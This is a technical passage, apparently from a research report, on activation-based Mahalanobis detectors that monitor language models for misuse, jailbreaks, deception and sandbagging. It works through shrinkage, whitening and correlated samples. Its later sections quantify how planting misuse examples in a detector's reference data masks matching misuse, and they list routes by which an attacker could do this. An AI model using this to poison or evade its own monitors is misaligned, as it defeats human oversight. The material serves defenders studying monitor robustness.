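The sample size in all the formulas is the number of independent examples. Activations from tokens in the same conversation are far from independent, because the conversation's topic, language and style persist from one token to the next. A defender who takes an activation from every token of 200 conversations, each 500 tokens long, therefore gets 100,000 vectors but far fewer independent examples to meet the requirement.

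*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that, in two language models, the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. This is partly because any 500 vectors span a sizeable part of the activation space, but the activations were also much more structured than artificial data without the same changes over time.

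The problem seems to be worse in deeper layers. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the correlation between activations at two positions in a text by averaging the dot product of the standardised activations. In Gemma 2 9B, this correlation faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers. They link the effect to features that stay active over long stretches of text, and removing those features reduced the correlation. Min and colleagues found backdoors mostly in the later half of the layers, so the layers a defender most wants to read may also provide the fewest independent examples per conversation.

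A simple model gives a sense of the loss. Suppose that, along some direction, any two tokens from the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, and tokens from different conversations are independent. For estimating the variance in that direction, N tokens from conversations of m tokens each are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho^2}$$

independent examples. With ρ = 0.3, the 100,000 tokens are worth about 2,200, little more than half the number of dimensions in Llama-3-8B's activations. For a property that stays fixed throughout a conversation, such as its language, ρ is close to 1 and the tokens are worth about 200. Directions that change quickly from token to token lose much less.

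Detectors that take one vector per prompt avoid this problem. RTV reads five tokens but treats them as coordinates of a single example, so it still has one example per prompt. A detector that scores every token can use all of them in the fit, but the defender should judge the sample size by the number of conversations and hold out whole conversations when setting the threshold. If tokens from one conversation are in both the fitted and held-out data, the held-out scores will be too low, for the same reason that reference scores are.

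The reference conversations also need to be long enough. Lubana and colleagues found that the effective dimensionality of activations grows steadily with position in the text. A covariance fitted to the first few hundred tokens of each conversation may therefore be wrong for later tokens, even with thousands of independent examples.

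## How the choice of shrinkage changes what is detected

Developers with too few examples to estimate a full covariance matrix usually use shrinkage because it keeps the inverse stable. Shrinkage also changes how much each direction counts towards the score, so it affects which kinds of misuse the detector can catch.

### What shrinkage does to each eigenvalue

Linear shrinkage blends the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

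$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma+\alpha\bar\lambda I$$

The principal directions stay the same, but each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ moves towards the average eigenvalue $\bar\lambda$ and becomes $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i+\alpha\bar\lambda$, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of shrinkage.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.01, with an average of 33.67, and α is 0.1:

| Eigenvalue | After shrinkage | Squared distance from a deviation of 1, before | After |
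|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 100 | 0.30 |

A deviation of 1 in the last direction is ten standard deviations, and it adds 100 to the squared distance before shrinkage but only 0.3 after. Benign squared distances average 3 before shrinkage, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so an extra 100 is easy to detect. After shrinkage, they average 1.3 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and an extra 0.3 is too small to distinguish from benign variation.

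This trade-off is worthwhile if the 0.01 was a sampling error. If the true variance is 1, the direction adds about 100 to a typical benign input's squared distance without shrinkage, and 0.3 with it. But shrinkage treats a direction the same way whether its variance is really small or only looks small in the sample.

Shrinkage affects a direction's weight differently above and below a variance of about $\alpha\bar\lambda/(1-\alpha)$, which is 3.7 in this example. Directions with much more variance than that keep nearly their original weight. Those with much less all get about the same weight, as they would under Euclidean distance. With α = 1, the whole score is Euclidean.

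The size of this effect depends on how widely the eigenvalues are spread. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, setting α to 0.1 lowers point B's distance from 8.9 to 6.5, which is still far above the threshold of 3. The effect is usually larger for activations because a few directions hold much of the variance and raise the average eigenvalue. If ten of 4,096 directions hold 90% of the variance, an α of 0.1 nearly doubles the estimated variance of a typical remaining direction and raises the smallest variances by a much larger factor.

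### How Ledoit–Wolf picks the amount

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published their formula for α in 2004. It aims for the α that minimises the expected squared error between the shrunk matrix and the true covariance Σ, added up over all the entries. If $\bar\lambda$ is the true average eigenvalue, the ideal value is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\Sigma-\bar\lambda I\rVert^2}$$

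The numerator is the sampling error, and the denominator is the squared distance between the sample covariance and the matrix it is blended with. Because Σ is unknown, the formula estimates the sampling error from the variation in individual examples' contributions to the covariance. More data reduces the sampling error and therefore α.

This is a sensible way to estimate a covariance matrix, but estimating the matrix well is a different goal from detecting misuse. For Gaussian data with true eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, the ideal α with 28 examples is about 0.1. A sample of that size estimates the variance in each direction to within about 27%, so the smallest estimate would typically be between 0.007 and 0.013. That is accurate enough for a detector, but the formula raises it to about 3.4.

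Squared error depends on the absolute size of each error, so shrinkage can reduce it while raising small eigenvalues by a large factor. A 27% error in the largest eigenvalue is an error of 27, while raising the smallest from 0.01 to 3.4 adds an error of only 3.4. Shrinkage here lowers the total expected squared error by about 10%, but it also cuts the weight of the direction with the smallest eigenvalue by a factor of more than 300.

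The same goal can also lead to too little shrinkage. Suppose one of 4,096 directions holds 90% of the variance, the other directions share the rest equally, and the defender has 400 examples. The ideal α is only about 0.006. The estimated variance is about 18 times too small in directions the sample doesn't span, so fresh benign inputs score far too high in them.

### Diagonal, ridge, nonlinear and truncated estimates

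The main alternatives differ in which directions they leave the detector sensitive to:

| Method | What it does | Directions it keeps | Directions it suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal covariance | Keeps each coordinate's variance and sets all correlations to zero | Single coordinates that vary little | Combinations that vary little only because coordinates are correlated |
| Fixed ridge term | Adds a constant to every eigenvalue | Those with variance well above the constant | Those with variance well below it |
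| Ledoit–Wolf | Moves eigenvalues towards their average, with α chosen from the data | Those above the changeover | Those below it |
| Oracle approximating shrinkage | The same, with an α designed for Gaussian data | Those above the changeover | Those below it |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | Corrects each eigenvalue separately | Low-variance directions that the sample supports | Directions whose low variance looks like sampling error |
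| Truncation to leading principal components | Drops all but the highest-variance directions | The leading ones | All the others, completely |

A ridge term of $\alpha\bar\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ gives the same ranking of inputs as linear shrinkage, because the two matrices differ only by a scalar factor. A fixed ridge constant, however, doesn't adapt to the scale of the data, so a value that works in one layer may do almost nothing in another with much larger activations.

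Oracle approximating shrinkage (2010) often gives a better α than Ledoit–Wolf when the sample is small and the data are Gaussian. It still applies one α to every direction and is designed to minimize the same squared error, so it has the same trade-off.

Ledoit and Wolf's later method, nonlinear shrinkage, is closer to what a detector needs. Ideally, it gives each of the sample's principal directions the true variance along that direction, so that each adds 1 on average to a fresh benign input's squared distance. It estimates those variances from the sample eigenvalues, using the theory of how sampling spreads eigenvalues out. If all the true variances were 1 and the defender had two examples per dimension, the sample eigenvalues would range from 0.09 to 2.91, and nonlinear shrinkage would pull them back to nearly 1. It could leave a small eigenvalue small if the sample supported that. It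 doesn't correct the directions, and none of the misuse detectors described so far uses it.

Truncation is the most drastic choice. With eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, a rule that keeps 99% of the variance would keep only the first direction. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) explains that as the leading components' share of the variance approaches 100%, the Mahalanobis distance approaches the distance measured on the remaining components alone, which are the ones truncation discards.

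Developers often combine truncation with shrinkage, as Liu and colleagues do. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector that keeps at most 32 principal components and then applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to each known source of prompts. Its detection rate levels off at about 32 components.

The covariance can still matter after truncation. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) detects defects in manufactured products by comparing each patch of an image with its nearest stored example. It keeps 99% of the variance and uses a fixed α of 0.07. With Euclidean distance in an otherwise similar pipeline, the AUROC for images of screws fell to 0.836, and Mahalanobis distance recovered much of the loss.

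### Comparing estimators on the same features

Talur and colleagues made the most direct comparison of estimators in a language model. They tested the plain sample covariance with a pseudoinverse, a diagonal covariance, linear shrinkage with α fixed at 0.1, and Ledoit–Wolf. All four used the same 768-dimensional RoBERTa features to recognise requests outside a chatbot's known intents. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 20 repetitions. ROSTD-coarse is a version of ROSTD with only three intents.

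| Dataset | Examples per class | Total points | Plain | Diagonal | α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-coarse | 5 | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD | 5 | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| ROSTD-coarse | 10 | 30 | 0.872 | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| SNIPS | 10 | 50 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
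| ROSTD | 10 | 120 | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.960 |

With five examples per class, all three corrected estimators beat the plain one on every dataset, by as much as 0.235, and differed from each other by at most about 0.005. On ROSTD-coarse, with the threshold set to catch 95% of invalid requests, each of them cut the share of valid requests flagged from 66% to about 16%.

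At these sample sizes, correcting the singular covariance matters much more than how the developer corrects it. With 15 points in 768 dimensions, the sample contains very little information about correlations, so the diagonal estimator loses almost nothing by ignoring them. Euclidean distance, which ignores the covariance altogether, might have worked as well, but Talur and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison.

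On CLINC150 with 1,500 points, where shrinkage no longer helps, the diagonal estimator is slightly worse than the others, perhaps because the sample is large enough for the correlations to help. Talur and colleagues, using ten examples of each CLINC150 intent, also found that shrinkage was far better when there were few intents and that the gap closed as they added more.

Choosing α from the data made no visible difference in any of these tests. But none of them shows which estimator gives the most reliable threshold in use. They also tested for off-topic requests rather than misuse, which might show up in different directions.

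### Where the misuse signal lies

Researchers disagree about which activation directions distinguish misuse from benign use. Shrinkage makes misuse harder to detect if it shows up in directions where benign activations vary little, but helps if it shows up in directions where they vary a lot, because the unshrunk Mahalanobis distance gives those directions too little weight.

The case for using low-variance directions comes largely from work on images. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, the nine leading components classified images with 94.1% accuracy and the other 503 with only 20.5%, yet those 503 still helped to tell anomalies from ordinary inputs. A network seems to use its high-variance directions for the distinctions it was trained to make, so the other directions vary little on ordinary inputs but can vary more on unusual ones. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*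 (2023) keeps only the components with the smallest variance, on the grounds that product defects are subtle. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes several other detectors that do the same.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with FrameShield, a detector for jailbreaks that present a harmful request in an innocent-looking frame, such as a film script. A small neural network first separates the model's activations into one vector for the prompt's goal and another for its framing. FrameShield then estimates the covariance of about 1,200 benign framing vectors, drops the leading directions that together account for 80% of the variance, and measures the Mahalanobis distance in the remaining directions.

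Using only the model's final layer, FrameShield was more accurate than JBShield, an earlier detector that reads internal states, on seven of eight models. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, FrameShield's accuracy was 79% and JBShield's was 66%. The low-variance directions therefore contain a usable signal, at least in these learned framing vectors. The main experiments don't compare these directions with the leading ones, which might have worked as well or better.

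Other language-model detectors rely on high-variance directions. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) takes the direction in which safe prompts vary most and flags prompts whose activations lie at an unusual angle to it. The 32-component jailbreak detector also seems to lose little by discarding thousands of low-variance directions.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) suggest that variance may be the wrong criterion for choosing components. They trained linear classifiers to detect deception from Llama-3.1-8B's activations on role-playing scenarios, then tested them on other kinds of deception. Using labelled examples of the new kind, they searched the 100 leading components and found sets of 8 to 15 that transferred well. Compared with using the full activations, this raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about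 insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

Taking the same number of components in order of variance did far worse on both. But Yoo and Skapars searched only the top 100 of 4,096 components, so their result is little evidence about the low-variance components, to which shrinkage gives less weight. Their classifiers also learn from labelled examples of deception, which a one-class detector doesn't have.

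### When whitening mutes the signal

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, makes the most detailed case that Mahalanobis distance can hide a signal. The argument concerns whitening, the step in which Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same variance.

Suppose unusual inputs differ from ordinary ones by a shift Δ in the mean, with the same covariance Σ. Balachandran proves that the AUROC of a one-class Mahalanobis detector then depends only on the Mahalanobis length of the shift:

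$$\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta=\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\sum_i\frac{s_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of the squared shift that lies along direction $i$. The detector responds to the length of the shift but cannot learn its direction, because it is never trained on unusual inputs. A supervised classifier does learn the direction, and can detect a signal that the one-class detector misses.

A second result compares this sum with the Euclidean one, which has no $\lambda_i$. If the variances differ, whitening always assigns a larger share of the separation to low-variance directions than Euclidean distance does. Balachandran calls this a textbook consequence of whitening and argues that it does harm when the signal lies in other directions, because errors in the smallest eigenvalues then add only noise to the score.

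For Gaussian data with plenty of examples, the percentage error in the estimated variance is about the same in every direction, so the smallest eigenvalues don't dominate the noise. These eigenvalues become a particular problem when there are few examples per dimension.

Whitening can hide a high-variance signal even if the covariance is known exactly. Suppose one of 77 directions holds nearly all the variance, and misuse shifts inputs by four standard deviations along it. This adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which has a standard deviation of 12.4 on benign inputs, so the score rises by only 1.3 standard deviations. Under squared Euclidean distance, the other 76 directions add almost no noise, and the same shift raises the score by about 11 standard deviations.

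Balachandran's measurements come from a 77-feature detector that switches off random sets of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different places in the input) and records how the model's representation changes. In four tests with images, text and scanned documents, the 10% of directions with the most variance contained 86% to 94% of the signal. The 10% with the least variance contained under 0.5% of the signal but accounted for 9% to 27% of the Mahalanobis separation.

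Balachandran then varied α from 0 (full whitening) to 1 (Euclidean distance) in six tests. The last column gives the AUROC of a supervised classifier trained on the same features.

| Ordinary inputs and unusual inputs | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 0.868 | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.994 |
| The same, adding noise instead of switching off heads | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.965 |
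| Photographs of objects and of house numbers | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Scanned documents and advertisements | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Scanned documents and forms | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.967 |
| Film reviews and sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.825 | 0.808 | 0.913 |

Euclidean distance was best in four of the six tests, with gains of up to 0.08, and full whitening was best or tied for best in the other two. No single α suits all six tests, even though they use the same kind of features.

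The published scores for the Ledoit–Wolf version match those for an α below 0.05, so the formula evidently gave almost no shrinkage. That is probably right for estimating the covariance, but in four tests detection worked better with much more shrinkage.

In four of the six tests, even the best α closed less than half of the gap to the supervised classifier. Shrinkage reweights directions only by their variance, so it can't supply information about which of them matter. Better features helped more than tuning α. In all six tests, a plain Mahalanobis distance on the model's own embeddings beat every setting of α on the 77 features.

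The study is also known for a much lower AUROC of 0.326, which arose because the detector's reference set included the class of documents it was supposed to flag, not because of whitening. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

None of these measurements uses the raw activations of a chat model, so they don't show where misuse appears in one. A precaution that needs little extra computation is to calculate two scores, one from the leading directions and one from the rest, and flag an input if either is too high. Setting each threshold at a false positive rate of 0.5% keeps the total at or below 1%. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, this raises each threshold only from 2.3 to 2.6 standard deviations above the benign average.

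## What a few wrong examples do to the detector

Shrinkage and the Mahalanobis distance both rely on the reference set to define normal variation. If some of its examples are misuse, the fitted covariance includes the difference between misuse and ordinary requests as normal variation, so later misuse of the same kind gets a lower score. The size of the drop depends mainly on the fraction of the reference set that is misuse and the number of dimensions the detector uses.

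### Deriving the masking effect

Suppose ordinary activations have mean 0 and covariance Σ, and a fraction ε of the reference set is misuse of one kind, with the same covariance but mean δ. The centre of this misuse group has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $D^2=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ when measured against the ordinary data alone.

A defender who fits one mean and one covariance to everything gets, with plenty of data,

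$$\hat\mu=\varepsilon\delta,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\Sigma+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The mean moves a little way towards the bad group. The covariance gains extra variance along δ, because the data now has two centres in that direction. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind, then yields the group centre's squared distance under the contaminated fit:

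$$D_{\text{fit}}^2=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2D^2}{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2}\;<\;\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The group's centre can't score above (1 − ε)/ε, however far the group lies from ordinary data. This limit holds for groups of any shape, as long as the fitted covariance has an inverse. With a single bad example among n, ε is 1/n and the limit is n − 1, which matches the upper limit from Pires and Branco apart from a small difference in how they define the covariance. *PCA leverage* (2015) relates the squared distance to leverage, a regression measure of how strongly one example pulls the fit towards itself.

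The table uses 15 dimensions, as in the detector from *Revisiting JBShield*, and a squared-distance threshold of 25, which flags 5% of ordinary inputs if the data are Gaussian. The bad group's centre is at D² = 100. Inputs in this group scatter around the centre, which adds about 14 to their average score, so the table gives both the centre's score and the inputs' average score.

| Share of reference set that is bad | Score of the group's centre | Ceiling | Average score of new inputs of this kind | Share of them flagged |
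|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | none | 115 | nearly all |
| 1% | 49 | 99 | 64 | nearly all |
| 5% | 16 | 19 | 30 | 78% |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 22 | 28% |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 18 | 10% |

At 1% contamination, the centre is still well above the threshold. At 5% it falls below, although the detector still catches most individual inputs because of their scatter. At 20%, the detector flags misuse only about twice as often as ordinary requests.

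The sample covariance has a breakdown point of one example, meaning that a single bad example can distort it without limit if that example is extreme enough. The bad examples here are only ten standard deviations out, but they distort the estimate as a group. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes the same problem in a factory that makes diaphragm parts. The ordinary Mahalanobis distances showed only a few isolated outliers, but a group of deformed parts could have shifted the mean and covariance enough to go unnoticed.

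### Which misuse a bad group hides

The contaminated covariance has extra variance only along δ. Suppose a second kind of misuse shifts activations in another direction, and let θ be the angle between the two shifts after whitening. If we ignore the small change in the mean, examples of the second kind keep at least 1 − cos²θ of their squared distance. They lose none of it at right angles and at most a quarter at 60 degrees. Jailbreaks left in the reference set by mistake therefore make similar jailbreaks harder to detect, but not necessarily insecure code.

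*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) makes the same point about image classifiers. Outliers in the training data add variance in directions unrelated to the image classes, which makes the distance less sensitive to unusual images that lie along those directions.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this selectivity in a detector that looks for backdoored images by comparing inputs with a trusted set. When the trusted set contained images with the same trigger as the test images, performance fell gradually, with AUROC still above 0.87 at 5% contamination. Images with a different trigger had a negligible effect. This pattern matches the derivation, but we can't infer much about covariance estimation from the size of the drop because the detector doesn't use a Mahalanobis distance.

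Because the effect is selective, varied mistakes also do less harm than repeated ones. If the bad 5% of the reference set is made up of ten equal groups shifted in unrelated directions, each group is only 0.5% of the data and has a ceiling of 199, compared with 19 for a single 5% group. Random labelling errors may well be this varied, but a batch of logs from one abusive customer would not be.

### Thousands of dimensions

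A score of 99 is far outside the normal range in 15 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, benign squared distances have a standard deviation of about 90, so an extra 99 is barely noticeable. The ceiling depends only on ε, but the margin needed to detect misuse grows with the square root of the dimension.

Suppose misuse adds 500 to the squared distance. A 4,096-dimensional detector with a clean reference set and a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate catches more than 99% of it. If 1% of the reference set is misuse of the same kind, misuse adds only about 82 and the detector catches about 7%. More extreme misuse would be only slightly easier to catch, because the ceiling on the added distance is 99, and at that level the detector catches only about 10%.

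The next table gives the contamination level at which the detector misses half of the matching misuse, even if that misuse is infinitely far from ordinary data. It assumes Gaussian activations, a single bad group, and a threshold that would give a 1% false positive rate if the detector were fitted to clean data.

| Dimensions | Detector with about this many | Threshold, squared distance | Contamination at which half is missed |
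|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | *Revisiting JBShield* | 30.6 | 5.5% |
| 48 | Min and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7 | 3.5% |
| 256 | Hua and colleagues, contrastive | 312 | 1.7% |
| 4,096 | Full activations of Llama-3-8B | 4,310 | 0.46% |

The 3.5% is seven of Min and colleagues' 200 reference examples, and the 0.46% is 46 of 10,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. The contrastive detector's row applies only to its distance from the benign reference data. The detector also measures distance from known misuse, and that may still catch the input.

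Real benign scores vary more than Gaussian ones, which raises the threshold and lowers these percentages further. Reducing the dimension before fitting lowers the number of samples needed, and it also lets the detector tolerate more mistakes in the reference set, provided the reduced features still separate misuse from ordinary use.

### Shrinkage under contamination

The word "robust" causes some confusion here because statisticians use it for estimators that withstand bad data, but it can also describe a shrinkage estimate that remains stable when the sample is small. Liu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in TrajGuard by saying they use shrinkage to improve numerical stability. *Revisiting JBShield* also uses shrinkage for this purpose, because a small calibration set can make the covariance hard to invert.

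Shrinkage offers no protection against bad examples, because they also raise the average eigenvalue that it blends in:

$$\bar\lambda_{\text{fit}}=\bar\lambda+\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{d}$$

Linear shrinkage adds α times this average variance to the variance in every direction, so the bad examples also raise the estimated variance in directions they never occupied. This doesn't happen with the plain sample covariance.

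Suppose 10 of 15 directions have a variance of 1 and the other 5 have a variance of 0.01. α is fixed at 0.1. The bad group makes up 5% of the reference set and lies 20 units away along one of the high-variance directions. A second kind of misuse moves inputs by 1 unit, or ten standard deviations, along a low-variance direction.

| Covariance estimate | Added to the squared distance by the second kind of misuse | In standard deviations of the benign score |
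|---|---|---|
| Plain, clean or contaminated | 100 | about 18 |
| Shrunk, clean | 13.2 | 2.8 |
| Shrunk, contaminated | 4.9 | 1.3 |

Shrinkage alone removes most of the signal, as in the earlier examples with small eigenvalues. Contamination then halves what is left, even though the bad examples are unrelated to this kind of misuse. Resetting the threshold wouldn't recover the lost signal, because the last column already accounts for the change in benign scores.

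Shrinkage can help slightly along δ, since it reduces large eigenvalues. In the first 15-dimensional example, with equal variances and 5% contamination, an α of 0.1 raises the score of the bad group's centre from 15.7 to 17.0, which is still below the threshold of 25.

Choosing α with Ledoit–Wolf doesn't solve the problem, because extreme examples raise the formula's estimate of sampling error. If m bad examples lie together at a very distant point, they dominate the calculation and α is roughly 1/m. A single extreme example can therefore push α close to 1, which makes the distance nearly Euclidean.

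### Twenty Swahili conversations

The Swahili test by Feng and colleagues is the clearest measurement of how much a few examples can change a language-model detector, although the examples it added belonged in the reference set. Adding 20 harmless conversations cut the monitor's false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while its average recall on misuse stayed at 44.8%. The monitor's safety classifier, used alone, flagged none of the Swahili conversations.

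Both results fit the masking derivation. The new examples add variance in the directions that distinguish Swahili from the rest of the reference set, and the scores of failures that differ in other ways hardly change.

A numerical check is harder because neither Feng and colleagues nor the PyPI page for their software, *MOOD Bench*, gives the number of safe conversations used in the fit. If it was about 62,000, as estimated earlier, the 20 additions would be 0.03% of the data and the ceiling would be about 3,100. If the 3,584-dimensional activations were also Gaussian, the threshold would be only about 200 above the average benign score, and under the formula nearly all the Swahili conversations would still be flagged.

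The real scores are evidently not that regular. Feng and colleagues report typical distances from 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared. With a spread that wide, the threshold could be several thousand above the average, and a ceiling of 3,100 might be low enough to keep the Swahili conversations below it. The classifier also rated these conversations as safe, so the monitor could flag them only if the distance outweighed that rating. A smaller reference set would also explain the result. With 4,000 conversations, the ceiling would be about 200, roughly the Gaussian margin.

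The covariance calculation uses activations but not labels, so 20 jailbreaks added by mistake could make similar jailbreaks look normal in the same way. Feng and colleagues recommend adding benign anomalies only after verifying that they are harmless, which takes little time for 20 conversations. A system that automatically added every input its users didn't complain about would skip this check.

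Even when the added examples are verified, the refit probably lowers the distance of harmful Swahili conversations along with harmless ones, since both share the language. Detecting the harmful ones then depends more on the classifier. The benchmark's Swahili conversations are all harmless, so the unchanged recall doesn't rule this out.

Chen and colleagues correct false alarms without refitting the detector. One of their detectors sorts safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and scores an input by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. They then rescale the scores separately in each cluster, using a labelled sample of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of unfamiliar harmless data. When the test included harmless data from two new sources, AUROC across six models rose from 0.265–0.750 to 0.962–0.986.

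This works because harmful and unfamiliar harmless inputs mostly fall into different clusters. On each model, half of the harmful inputs fell into between two and nine clusters, half of the unfamiliar harmless ones fell into between one and three, and the two sets of clusters never overlapped. The labels therefore let the method lower scores for one group without lowering them for the other. The method requires labelled misuse, and Chen and colleagues tested it on cluster distances rather than on a single Mahalanobis distance.

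### Separating the covariance from the threshold

Wrong examples can also raise the threshold if the defender sets it from contaminated scores, even when the mean and covariance are perfect. Suppose the defender sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of calibration scores, but 5% of those scores come from misuse and are higher than all the benign ones. The threshold then falls among the misuse scores, so the detector catches only a fifth of similar misuse and flags almost no benign inputs.

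Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, isolate this effect. They set thresholds from calibration scores that played no part in fitting the detector, and prove that contamination lowers the false positive rate as long as bad examples tend to score higher than good ones. They then compared thresholds from contaminated and clean scores with the same fitted detector, using six image collections and a target false positive rate of 1%:

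| Contamination | Actual false positive rate | Extra detections with clean calibration scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% |

At 5% contamination, a clean threshold nearly doubled the number of outliers caught, with no change to the detector. The gain was smaller at a target of 3%, where the clean threshold caught 45% more outliers.

The two effects combine when the defender uses the same contaminated data to estimate the covariance and set the threshold. In the 15-dimensional example with 5% contamination, the detector would catch about 83% of the matching misuse if its threshold were reset to flag 5% of clean inputs. If the defender instead sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the contaminated reference scores, and the reference set is large, the detector catches about 64% and its false positive rate falls to about 2%. A small batch of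 verified inputs is enough to correct the threshold, but not the covariance.

Deleting the highest-scoring examples without checking them is a poor remedy. When Bashari and colleagues deleted as many top-scoring examples as there were outliers, they also removed good ones, and at 5% contamination the false positive rate rose to 3.6% instead of the intended 1%. Checking the 50 highest-scoring examples by hand and deleting only the real outliers worked much better, raising detections by 79% and keeping the false positive rate at 0.8%. Checking 50 random examples instead was useless at the 1% target, because 50 examples are too few to set that threshold.

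Bashari and colleagues' method relies on bad examples having high scores, but masking lowers those scores. They found that reviewers caught a smaller share of the outliers as contamination of the detector's training data increased. A defender who suspects contamination would do better to choose examples for review by their robust distance.

An operator who faces too many false alarms may also raise the threshold on purpose. Chen and colleagues warn that this lets more unsafe inputs through. A higher threshold lowers sensitivity to every kind of misuse, whereas adding verified examples lowers it mainly for inputs that resemble those examples.

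### Contaminated API traffic

A recent test on language-model traffic shows that contamination can also have the opposite effect on false alarms. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector meant to catch people who send a model many queries to train a copy of it. The detector converts queries to text embeddings and compares a window of 1,500 queries with past benign traffic. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of points differ in distribution, and has no covariance matrix.

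They put attack queries into the benign reference traffic, recalculated the threshold, and tested windows with different shares of attack queries. The results are averages over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, from one random seed:

| Attack queries in the reference traffic | Clean windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% flagged | Windows with 100% flagged |
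|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

Contamination of 1% halved the detection rate in the hardest case and made little difference in the other cases. At 5% and 10%, the detector flagged most clean windows and almost never flagged windows whose share of attack queries matched that of the reference traffic.

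The share of windows flagged depends on the gap between the attack share in the window and the attack share in the reference traffic. When the gap is five percentage points in either direction, the detector flags 57% to 63% of windows, and when it is ten points, the detector flags 90% to 94%. This is as expected, because the squared discrepancy between two such mixtures is proportional to the square of the gap. A clean window looks anomalous because it contains fewer attacks than the reference traffic.

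Statisticians call this kind of error "swamping". *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) defines it as the case in which outliers distort a method so much that regular observations look like outliers, the reverse of masking.

A Mahalanobis detector that scores one input at a time should be much less prone to swamping. In the masking derivation, a bad group moves the mean by εδ and adds variance in the same direction. The shift therefore adds at most ε/(1 − ε) to a benign input's average squared distance, or 0.05 at 5% contamination, and the extra variance lowers benign scores by more than that. Liu, Guo and Dong included a Mahalanobis detector in their main comparison but didn't test it with contaminated reference traffic, so this difference remains a prediction.

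If it is right, contamination is harder to notice in a Mahalanobis detector. An operator whose system starts flagging 63% of clean traffic will investigate. But in the 15-dimensional example, 5% contamination lowers the false positive rate from 5% to about 2%, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement.

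## Whether an attacker can shift the covariance through the calibration data

To change a detector's covariance estimate, an attacker needs a way to add inputs to the reference set, a large enough share of that set, and inputs whose activations shift the estimate as intended. How hard this is depends largely on where the defender gets the reference data.

### Routes into the reference set

In the earlier Gaussian calculations, a detector missed at least half of one kind of misuse once that misuse made up about 3.5% of a 48-dimensional reference set, or 0.46% of a 4,096-dimensional one. The table applies those shares to three common sources of reference data.

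| Source | Who could plant examples | How many it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, curated set | An insider, or a supplier of the data | 7 of Min and colleagues' 200 |
| Public dataset | Anyone who can contribute before the defender downloads it | About 950 of 206,000, the size of Chen and colleagues' pooled data |
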